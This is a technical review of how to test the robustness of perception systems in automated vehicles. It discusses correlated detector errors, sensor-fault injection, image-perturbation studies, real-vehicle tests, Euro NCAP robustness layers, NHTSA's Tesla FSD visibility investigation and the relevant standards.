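Several networks can use the same recorded test images only if their output doesn't affect later images. When a network's output makes the car brake, for example, the images that follow change, so each version of the network needs its own simulation.

Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins in the Cloud*, ran a small test of this kind. A simulated car drives through a city centre and meets a broken-down vehicle in its lane. A camera network has to detect the vehicle in time for an emergency stop. They tried four detectors at eight times of day, from 5 am to 7 pm, in eight kinds of weather, for a total of 4 × 8 × 8 = 256 runs. A run passed if there was no collision.

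| Detector | Passed, of 64 |
|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 64 |
| YOLOv2-tiny | 27 |
| YOLOv3 | 64 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 55 |

A computing cluster ran 32 simulations at once and finished each batch within three minutes, so all 256 took about 24 minutes of computing. Running them one after another would have taken almost 13 hours. If the four detectors had only processed recorded images, 64 sets would have been enough for all of them.

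The detectors are old, and Samak and colleagues present them only as examples. One run per combination is weak evidence. The 64 runs aren't a random sample of real driving, and even if they were, 64 passes would only show that the collision rate is below about 5%. The study is more useful for showing that a university cluster can now run a few hundred complete simulations quickly.

### Testing each layer separately

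Functional decomposition reduces the number of tests by splitting the driving system into layers and testing each one only against the factors that affect it. Hoss and colleagues use Amersbach and Winner's version. Its first layers cover what is visible from the sensors' positions, the raw sensor data, and the perception software, which produces the world model. Later layers interpret the situation, plan a manoeuvre and carry it out. The height of the sun, for example, affects the sensors and the perception software but should not affect the planner, which receives only a list of objects.

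The tester first turns a requirement for the whole car into one for each layer. "No avoidable collision" might become "detect a stationary car at 40 m" for perception and "brake in time for any detected car" for planning and control.

For nine motorway scenarios, Amersbach and Winner estimated that covering all triples of values would take 6.8 million tests of the complete system but only 50,000 tests of separate layers. For 10-way combinations, testing layers separately would reduce the number from 670 trillion to 31 trillion, which is still too many to run. They calculated these numbers from assumed factors and levels and did not run the tests.

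In a smaller example, the sun has 72 positions, the gap to the car ahead and its speed have ten levels each, and fog, rain and road curvature have five each. Covering every combination of values for any three factors takes at least 72 × 10 × 10 = 7,200 tests. If perception depends only on sun, gap, fog and rain, and planning only on gap, speed and curvature, testing the two layers separately takes at least 3,600 + 500 = 4,100 tests, or 43% fewer. If each layer only needs all pairs covered, the minimum drops to 720 + 100 = 820 tests, 89% fewer than the original 7,200.

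Most of the saving in this example comes from replacing triples with pairs. The published estimate also assumes that a single layer needs less coverage than the whole system because it is simpler, and that assumption seems to account for most of the estimated reduction too. No data on driving systems supports the assumption, and it is especially doubtful for perception networks, where several mild disturbances can add up to a failure.

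Decomposition also assumes that the whole car is safe if every layer passes its own tests. This assumption can fail when one factor affects several layers, as rain does. With the stopping formula from the NIST study, a car at 60 km/h needs 36 m to stop on dry asphalt and 74 m on wet asphalt with poor grip. A detector that finds a stationary vehicle at 40 m in heavy rain passes its test, and the brakes pass theirs if they slow the car as hard as the road allows, but the car still crashes because it can't stop within 40 m.

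Links between layers can be easy to overlook. In Samak and colleagues' simulations, rain and snow also changed the grip of the tyres. A separate program chose between headlights and fog lights, and its choice strongly affected the results in rain and fog. A tester who assigned the lights to the control layer would leave them out of the perception tests. The requirements for each layer therefore have to account for shared factors, and some tests of the complete car have to vary those factors for all layers together.

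### When several networks miss the same car

Suppose three networks look for vehicles, and each misses 5% of them in fog. The car has a problem only if all three miss the same vehicle. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.05³ = 0.0125% of cases. If they always fail together, it happens in 5%, which is 400 times as often. The three separate scores are the same in both situations. (The joint rate could even be zero if the errors never coincided, but that is unlikely when fog causes all of them.)

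A single shared cause of failure can make the joint miss rate far higher than multiplying the networks' individual miss rates suggests. Suppose the fog is so dense in 4% of the foggy cases that the vehicle isn't visible to any of the cameras. In the other 96%, each network misses about 1% independently. Each network still misses 5% overall, but all three miss in just over 4% of cases, about 320 times the rate given by multiplication, and a fourth camera network would hardly reduce this.

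For two networks with the same miss rate $p$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the probability that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.05$, it is 0.25% for independent errors, 0.7% for a correlation of 0.1 and 3.1% for a correlation of 0.6.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between the errors of simple networks that classify handwritten letters or small photographs. Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58 for the letters and from about 0.74 to 0.66 for the photographs. To check whether difficult images explained the shared errors, they grouped the images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was at least 0.23 in every group.

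These networks are much simpler than a vehicle detector, so the exact values may not carry over. In a more relevant experiment, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven detectors on 2,000 images from the CARLA driving simulator. They counted how often detectors made the same error, including both missed objects and false boxes. Two closely related detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, shared errors on 14.5% of objects. If their errors were independent, their separate error rates would give at most about 3.6%. FCOS and SSD, which are built differently, shared the fewest errors of any pair at 7.1%, still nearly twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

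Adding different detectors helped more than adding cameras. One detector with five cameras, spaced 30 cm apart, got 9.7% of objects wrong in every image. With two different detectors and one camera, the share that both got wrong was 9.6%. With five detectors, the share that all of them got wrong fell to 4.4%, so a perfect rule for combining them could get the rest right.

Simple voting rules scored far lower. Keeping every box that any of the five detectors found gave an mAP of 0.563, and keeping only those that at least half of them found gave 0.559, both below the 0.588 of RetinaNet alone. Combining detectors catches more objects but also collects their false boxes, and a stricter rule removes correct boxes along with false ones. With four detectors, the at-least-half rule reached 0.609, slightly better than RetinaNet.

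Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent subsystems would cut the number of labelled frames needed for road testing, in their best case, from 1.5 trillion to 52 million. With a correlation of only 0.01 between the subsystems, the number rises to 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as many frames as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy does not reduce the testing needed.

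A tester can count joint failures directly for the more frequent errors that robustness tests measure. This requires running all the networks on the same scenes under the same configurations and storing every result, not just the averages. If 1,000 independent foggy cases contain no joint miss, the joint rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That is a weaker claim than the 0.0125% from multiplying, but it doesn't depend on an untested assumption.

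### Sensor faults that reach the steering and brakes

Cameras and lidar work in different ways, so their errors should coincide less often than those of two camera networks. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Tian, Ding and colleagues tested how well this difference protects a complete driving system. Their method, FADE, adds 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault to Baidu's Apollo software, the only system they tested.

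Each fault got 100 simulated scenarios. FADE first runs a scenario without the fault and continues only if Apollo drives safely. It then uses a genetic search to find fault settings that make the driving worse. A safety violation can be a collision, but also blocking other traffic, breaking the speed limit, running a red light, or failing to reach the destination in time. Averaged over ten repetitions, some of the results were:

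| Fault | Camera: violations per 100 scenarios | Lidar: violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor points in the wrong direction | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor in the wrong position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Most harmful fault | 34.2 (broken lens) | 95 (wrong direction) |
| Least harmful fault | 0.2 (mist on the lens) | 51 (circuit noise) |

Apollo performs well under many camera faults because the lidar still supplies the positions of obstacles, but it performs badly under every lidar fault. The lidar therefore compensates for the camera much more than the reverse, which separate scores for the two networks wouldn't show.

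FADE searched for harmful settings, so the numbers aren't failure rates for the road. It is also unclear whether the camera and lidar faults were equally severe. For comparison, Tian and colleagues used an older set of disturbances that included fog for both sensors and caused only 0.3 violations. Dense fog would very likely cause more violations than that in a car that relies on cameras and lidar, so the simulated fog was probably mild.

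A shift in the camera's colour balance caused 9.4 violations, all involving traffic lights. With a red tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. With a yellow tint, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on. Lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so it can't back up the traffic-light network.

Pairing every fault in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit with every fault of a different sensor would give 2,875 pairs, before counting severity levels. Tian and colleagues paired only faults with a common cause, such as a bumpy road that knocks both sensors out of place. They report that strong light in the camera and lidar together caused significantly more violations. Misaligning both sensors caused 95.9, but misaligning the lidar alone had already caused up to 95, which left little room for an increase.

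They also tried five of the faults on a real vehicle with Apollo, using paper to cover part of the lens, a bright torch for strong light and cardboard boxes in place of people and cars. On average, 60% of the selected violations occurred again with a covered lens, 80 to 82% with a misaligned lidar and 92% with strong light. This is good evidence that faults found harmful in simulation are also harmful on a real vehicle. But they chose only faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the apparently harmless ones are harmless on the road.

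Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods can also mask a degraded sensor without identifying which one is faulty. If the lidar compensates for a blind camera, the fused output passes its test, but the car has lost its backup and the next lidar fault can be dangerous. Testers should therefore score the separate networks as well as the fused result, and check whether the car detects the degraded sensor.

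### Which networks to test most

With hundreds of thousands of verdicts, engineers have to decide which networks deserve the most attention. Choosing those with the lowest scores is a poor method, because a score doesn't reflect how much an error matters for driving. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) analyse how different kinds of perception error change the car's behaviour. A tester can do this without images, for example by deleting some vehicles from the planner's object list and checking whether the car still brakes.

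A network's priority should depend on how often the relevant condition occurs, how often the network fails in it, whether anything else catches the error, and how much harm follows. Suppose a camera network misses 10% of vehicles in low sun and the lidar misses 5% of those, so the car misses 0.5% of vehicles. A traffic-light network misreads 2% of lights in low sun, but it has no backup, so all of these errors reach the planner. If the harm is similar, the traffic-light network should come first, even though its own error rate is lower than the camera network's.

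The 5% has to be measured on the vehicles the camera missed in low sun. If the same light also disturbs the lidar, and the lidar misses 40% of those vehicles instead of 5%, the car misses 4% of vehicles and the order reverses. FADE's results suggest this is a realistic concern.

Suppose this ranking identifies eight of the 40 networks as critical. Testing those eight on all 9,216 configurations and the other 32 on the 21 pairwise tests would reduce the verdicts from 368,640 to 74,400. Engineers would have to repeat the ranking whenever the fusion software changes, because the new version may remove a network's backup.

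## Tests of complete vehicles

Ranking networks by importance assumes that engineers know which perception errors lead to bad driving. They can find out directly by disturbing the sensors of a complete vehicle and observing how it drives. Few researchers have done this, and in their results a poor component score predicted driving failures moderately well at best.

### Disturbed images and simulated drives

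In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) collected image disturbances from the literature. Their search returned 2,943 papers, which they read in order of rank until ten in a row added nothing new. They found 38 types of disturbance, from sensor noise and fog to zigzag lines drawn across the image. They dropped five that produced invalid scenes, such as rotations that can turn the road upside down. They also dropped zoom blur, which took 96 ms per image, too slow for a simulator running at 30 frames per second.

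That left 32 types with five intensities each. The highest intensity was the last one at which the researchers could still understand the scene.

For the component test, they ran the segmentation network SegFormer on rendered street images with known labels. For the system test, they used DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. It drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, which makes 50 drives per disturbance and simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds. Some of the results, averaged over the five intensities:

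| Disturbance | Segmentation IoU | Udacity: drives completed | Donkey Car: drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Stronger colours | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Impulse noise and a disturbance that blends random parts of the image degraded segmentation the most, but impulse noise hardly affected the driving. Snow barely affected segmentation but ended 70% of the drives in Udacity. Across the 31 published results that include both measures, the correlation between IoU and completed drives is 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car. With so few results, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

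These results show that a tester can't take a list of harmful disturbances from one network and apply it to another. They don't prove that component scores are useless, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks, and DAVE-2 never uses SegFormer's output. Even the results from the two simulators correlate only weakly (0.30). Lambertenghi and colleagues think this is because Udacity models tyre friction while Donkey Car moves the car with simpler equations. DAVE-2 was also trained separately for each simulator, which could matter just as much.

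They also conclude that every disturbance exposes failures, but in their own table zigzag lines caused no failure in 100 drives and left the segmentation score unchanged. The lines did make the steering less steady in Udacity, where the measure of side-to-side movement rose from 2.8% to 17.4%.

### A real car with artificial weather

To find out whether a component's score predicts how well a vehicle drives with it, researchers have to test the same system both as a component and in the vehicle. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco did this in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), using a Volkswagen Passat on a public street. The car drove at 20 km/h on a route up to 450 m long, with three bends, no lane markings, and parked cars partly blocking the lane.

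They tested two driving systems. One is a network similar to DAVE-2, trained on 292,000 camera images from the same street. The other uses lidar and separate software for perception, planning and control. Its perception software groups nearby lidar points into boxes with a geometric algorithm rather than a neural network, so its results may not carry over to neural networks.

The study covers 41 camera and 31 lidar disturbances. Lambertenghi and colleagues first applied them to a recorded 128-second drive with 3,840 images and 640 point clouds. They measured how much each camera disturbance changed the steering command, and what share of the original detections remained under each lidar disturbance. Both measures compare the system's disturbed output with its undisturbed output, not with correct labels.

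The next stage was hardware-in-the-loop testing, which here meant replaying the recorded data on the car's own computers without driving the car. It tested only whether the software could add each disturbance to a camera image within 33 ms and to a point cloud within 200 ms.

The tests of complete vehicles left out some of the most relevant conditions because simulating them took too long. Adding artificial fog to a camera image took 288 ms and adding rain took 40 ms, so the camera system never drove with either. Two lidar snow models took 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud. For lidar, the researchers wrote faster versions, which thin out distant points by the same exponential rule as the fog equation for images and add false echoes close to the car. They describe the fast fog as more effective than the slow models because only 52% of detections remained at its harshest level, compared with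 73% and 87%. But they did not match the levels to a physical visibility, so the fast fog may just be thicker.

In the last stage, the software added the disturbances to the live sensor data while the car drove. The researchers tested each disturbance at its highest level first and tried lower levels only after a failure. At least one run failed for 15 of the 36 camera disturbances they could test on the road, and for 16 of the 20 lidar disturbances.

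### Where recorded data and driving disagree

The table shows some of the largest mismatches. Each steering error is the square root of the published mean squared error, converted to degrees at the steering wheel.

| Disturbance | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Raindrops, camera | 51° steering error | Completed at the highest level |
| JPEG compression, camera | 34° steering error | Oversteered at the three highest levels |
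| High-pass filter, camera | 18° steering error | Collided near the end at the highest level |
| Random loss of points, lidar | 74% of detections kept | Completed at the highest level |
| Fewer laser beams, lidar | 75% of detections kept | Collided at two of three levels |
| Impulse noise, lidar | 96% of detections kept | Failed at all three levels |

Across all settings tested both on recorded data and in driving, steering error on the recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.56 with driving failures (95% interval 0.46 to 0.64). For lidar, the share of lost detections had a correlation of 0.40 with failures (interval 0.16 to 0.61). Errors in the positions of detected objects had no clear connection with failures. Recorded data are therefore useful for roughly ranking disturbances, but a tester who dropped every disturbance with a small effect on recorded data would have missed several that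 made the car crash.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five most harmful settings at each level. The camera lists for steering error and driving failures had no settings in common, while the lidar lists for detections and driving failures shared two of five. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because nearly every setting was run only once, so its failure rate is either 0 or 100%. About 36 camera settings tie for the highest failure rate, so the top five depends on how the researchers broke the tie.

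Each result in the table is also uncertain because it comes from a single run, so some of the failures at mild settings could be due to chance. In a later experiment, the undisturbed camera system completed all three of its runs, but even that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

Still, there are good reasons to expect a mismatch. On the road, unlike in a recording, a steering error changes the next image, which may show a view that the network never saw in training. Averages also don't show when errors happen. In the lidar runs that succeeded, the software detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 m, but it sometimes lost a car for a few frames, which can keep the planner from settling on a path. The lidar score also doesn't count false objects, which noisy points could well create.

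Failures also clustered in a few places, particularly in the middle of the route, where the camera system steered too much or too little in a bend or drifted into parked cars. A disturbance that is harmless on a straight road can cause a crash 50 m further on. The study used only one street, so it can't show how the results would change elsewhere.

### Real raindrops and mud

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained the camera network on a mixture of clean and disturbed images, which doubled the training set. They tested the original and retrained networks by driving with each one three times in each of four real conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and low sun. The original network completed one of its 12 runs, and the retrained network completed all 12. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, but both networks were trained on the street where they were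 tested.

The original network completed the route with the highest level of artificial raindrops, but failed all three runs with real ones. The comparison is imperfect because the real test used a slightly longer route on a different day. It still suggests that the artificial raindrops were too easy, and that an engineer who relied on them could approve a system that fails with real raindrops. The component tests have the same problem with synthetic weather.

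### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has long tested automatic emergency braking on dry proving grounds in good light. A car that does well in these tests can do much worse on a dark road. Euro NCAP's 2026 rules therefore add "robustness layers", which vary the standard tests. According to *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, these layers apply fully to frontal collisions and lane departures.

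Euro NCAP's standard range is the traditional test, in which robots steer the car and every speed is precisely controlled. It forms a grid of speeds and impact positions. The manufacturer predicts the car's result for each cell, Euro NCAP calculates the score from these predictions, and a laboratory checks a random selection of cells. An extended range covers a wider set of values.

The robustness layers fall into a perception group and a control group. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, describe them as follows:

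| Group | What changes | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: appearance | Type, colour or shape of the other road user | Field data |
| Perception: adverse weather | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or humidity | Field data |
| Perception: lighting and clutter | Darkness at 1 lux, glare from the sun or headlights, traffic signs, bystanders | Partly track tests |
| Control: target's movement | Speed, acceleration, starting position or heading | Track tests |
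| Control: driver input | A person steers normally before the crash instead of a robot | Track tests |

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives laboratories instructions that include physical set-ups for clutter, obstructed views, glare, and changes in speed and starting position. In one set-up, a pedestrian crosses at 8 km/h. An appendix to Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) covers which robustness layers apply to each scenario.

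Random checks keep manufacturers fairly honest, but they can miss isolated errors. If a manufacturer is too optimistic about 10% of the cells and the laboratory checks ten cells at random, the laboratory has about a 35% chance of missing all the errors.

Field data for weather are a bigger weakness. Testers cannot produce fog with a chosen visibility, such as 80 m, on a public road, so the evidence depends on the weather the manufacturer's cars happened to meet. Perez and colleagues describe the weather layer as a check that the function is available in rain, fog or ice. But a braking system can be available in fog and still detect a pedestrian too late. Field data would need to include detection distances at known visibilities to rule this out.

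### One camera and one radar on a proving ground

Perez and colleagues measured how much the layers tested on the track affect perception. They fitted a saloon car with a production camera behind the windscreen and a production long-range radar in the grille, and compared the sensors' outputs with satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm. The main measure is the detection rate, the share of a sensor's outputs in which it detects the target, calculated for each distance range.

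Night had by far the largest effect. The camera detected the target much less often at night and misjudged its distance and speed, while the radar was barely affected. The study didn't test a fused output or whether the car would have braked.

Changing the target's heading, which belongs to the control group, also affected the sensors. The camera detected fewer targets between 100 and 150 m and made larger distance errors at closer range, and the radar's sideways position error grew. The two groups therefore don't fully separate perception from control, and a manufacturer whose car fails a heading test can't assume that the braking logic is at fault.

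The analysis is lenient at long range because it rejects a detection only if its position error exceeds both 5 m and 15% of the target's distance. At 100 m, a detection that is 14 m off still counts. In crossing scenarios, usually neither sensor detected the target early enough to show the effect of a layer.

The study left out the weather layer because Euro NCAP intends to cover it with field data. It also left out appearance, because proving grounds use artificial targets and a sensor might reject a recoloured dummy that doesn't look enough like a real person. Perez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. That conclusion seems premature, because the camera performs poorly at night and the study has no results for rain or fog. Perez and colleagues themselves expect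 weather and appearance to have a significant effect.

### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Crashes on public roads are the only test of the whole vehicle and its driver together. In October 2024, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone.

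On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had linked nine crashes, one of them fatal, to the problem and was examining six more incidents. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can pursue a recall, as Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* explains, but it isn't a finding that the cars are defective.

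The alleged defect is that Tesla's software fails to detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras and to warn the driver, as it is supposed to. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

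A late warning is of little use at high speed. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m each second, and its stopping distance on dry asphalt is 81 m according to the formula in the NIST stop-sign study. A good test of such a warning system would therefore measure whether it reacts and how many seconds before a possible impact it does so.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes.

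In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for much of the data that a robustness test would produce. These include the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density if Tesla knows it. It also asked for the numbers of correct and false alarms from the warning system, and how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test it. If Tesla has these figures, they would be more informative about perception than the nine crashes.

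The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle can't clear, such as airborne dust or bright light. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A wet night with a dirty lens could therefore seriously impair the cameras and still fall outside the investigation.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for a question about updates that reduce false braking in poor visibility. Reducing false detections can increase the number of missed objects, and NHTSA asked Tesla to report any such trade-off.

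### What nine crashes can show

The crashes show that the failure happens on real roads, in glare and dust, with a driver at the wheel. They also show that several parts can fail together, as when the perception software loses track of the vehicle ahead, the warning system gives no alert, and the driver doesn't take over in time. Testing a single detector would not reveal this sequence.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't show how often perception fails, because nobody has published how far those vehicles drove with FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA asked for the mileage in each driving mode but not in each kind of weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't supply that figure. If the mileage were known, the rate would still be uncertain, because nine observed crashes are consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 4 to 17.

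They also can't show that reduced visibility makes a crash more likely, although it very probably does. The investigation covers only crashes in reduced visibility, so there is nothing to compare them with. And it doesn't count cases in which FSD missed a vehicle but the driver braked in time, which may be far more common.

NHTSA believes that some crashes may also be missing, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labels prevented it from identifying all crashes in the same way. In August 2025, the agency also opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it says it has fixed.

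Published crash reports often leave out the cause. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in a traffic lane with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted why the cars had stopped. The cameras might have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, or the cars might have stopped for a reason unrelated to perception. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also omits the cause of three later crashes. To attribute a crash to perception, an investigator needs the camera images, the list of objects the software produced, and the planned path from the seconds before impact.

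### Where the standards leave the number open

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, doesn't specify how many cases or kilometres to test, or whether tests should cover pairs or triples of conditions. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to identify conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, such as low sun, test them, and search for unknown ones. They also have to set and justify an acceptable level of risk and a target for the amount of testing.

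ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires developers to derive data requirements from the conditions in which the system will work, and to argue that the training and test data cover those conditions well enough. It sets no general minimum number of foggy images, which is reasonable because a traffic-light network and a lidar detector need different amounts of data.

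The UN rules are more specific about individual abilities. UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a system limited to 60 km/h to detect other vehicles at least 46 m ahead. By the NIST study's formula, that is enough to stop on dry asphalt (36 m) but not on wet asphalt with poor grip (74 m). The system must also recognise conditions that shorten its detection range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The regulation lists test scenarios, such as a car cutting in, and leaves the exact values to the testing authority. It doesn't require tests of every combination of weather and light.

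The UN's wider assessment method for automated driving combines simulation, track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after sale. This combination is sensible because each part can reveal problems that the others miss, but the UN doesn't specify how many simulated or real cases are enough.

A manufacturer could run 299 independent cases in each of the 21 pairwise configurations of the Bosch example, or 6,279 in total. If none failed, it could claim with 95% confidence for any one configuration that the failure rate is below 1%. The manufacturer and the approval authority would still have to decide whether 21 configurations are enough and whether a 1% failure rate is safe.
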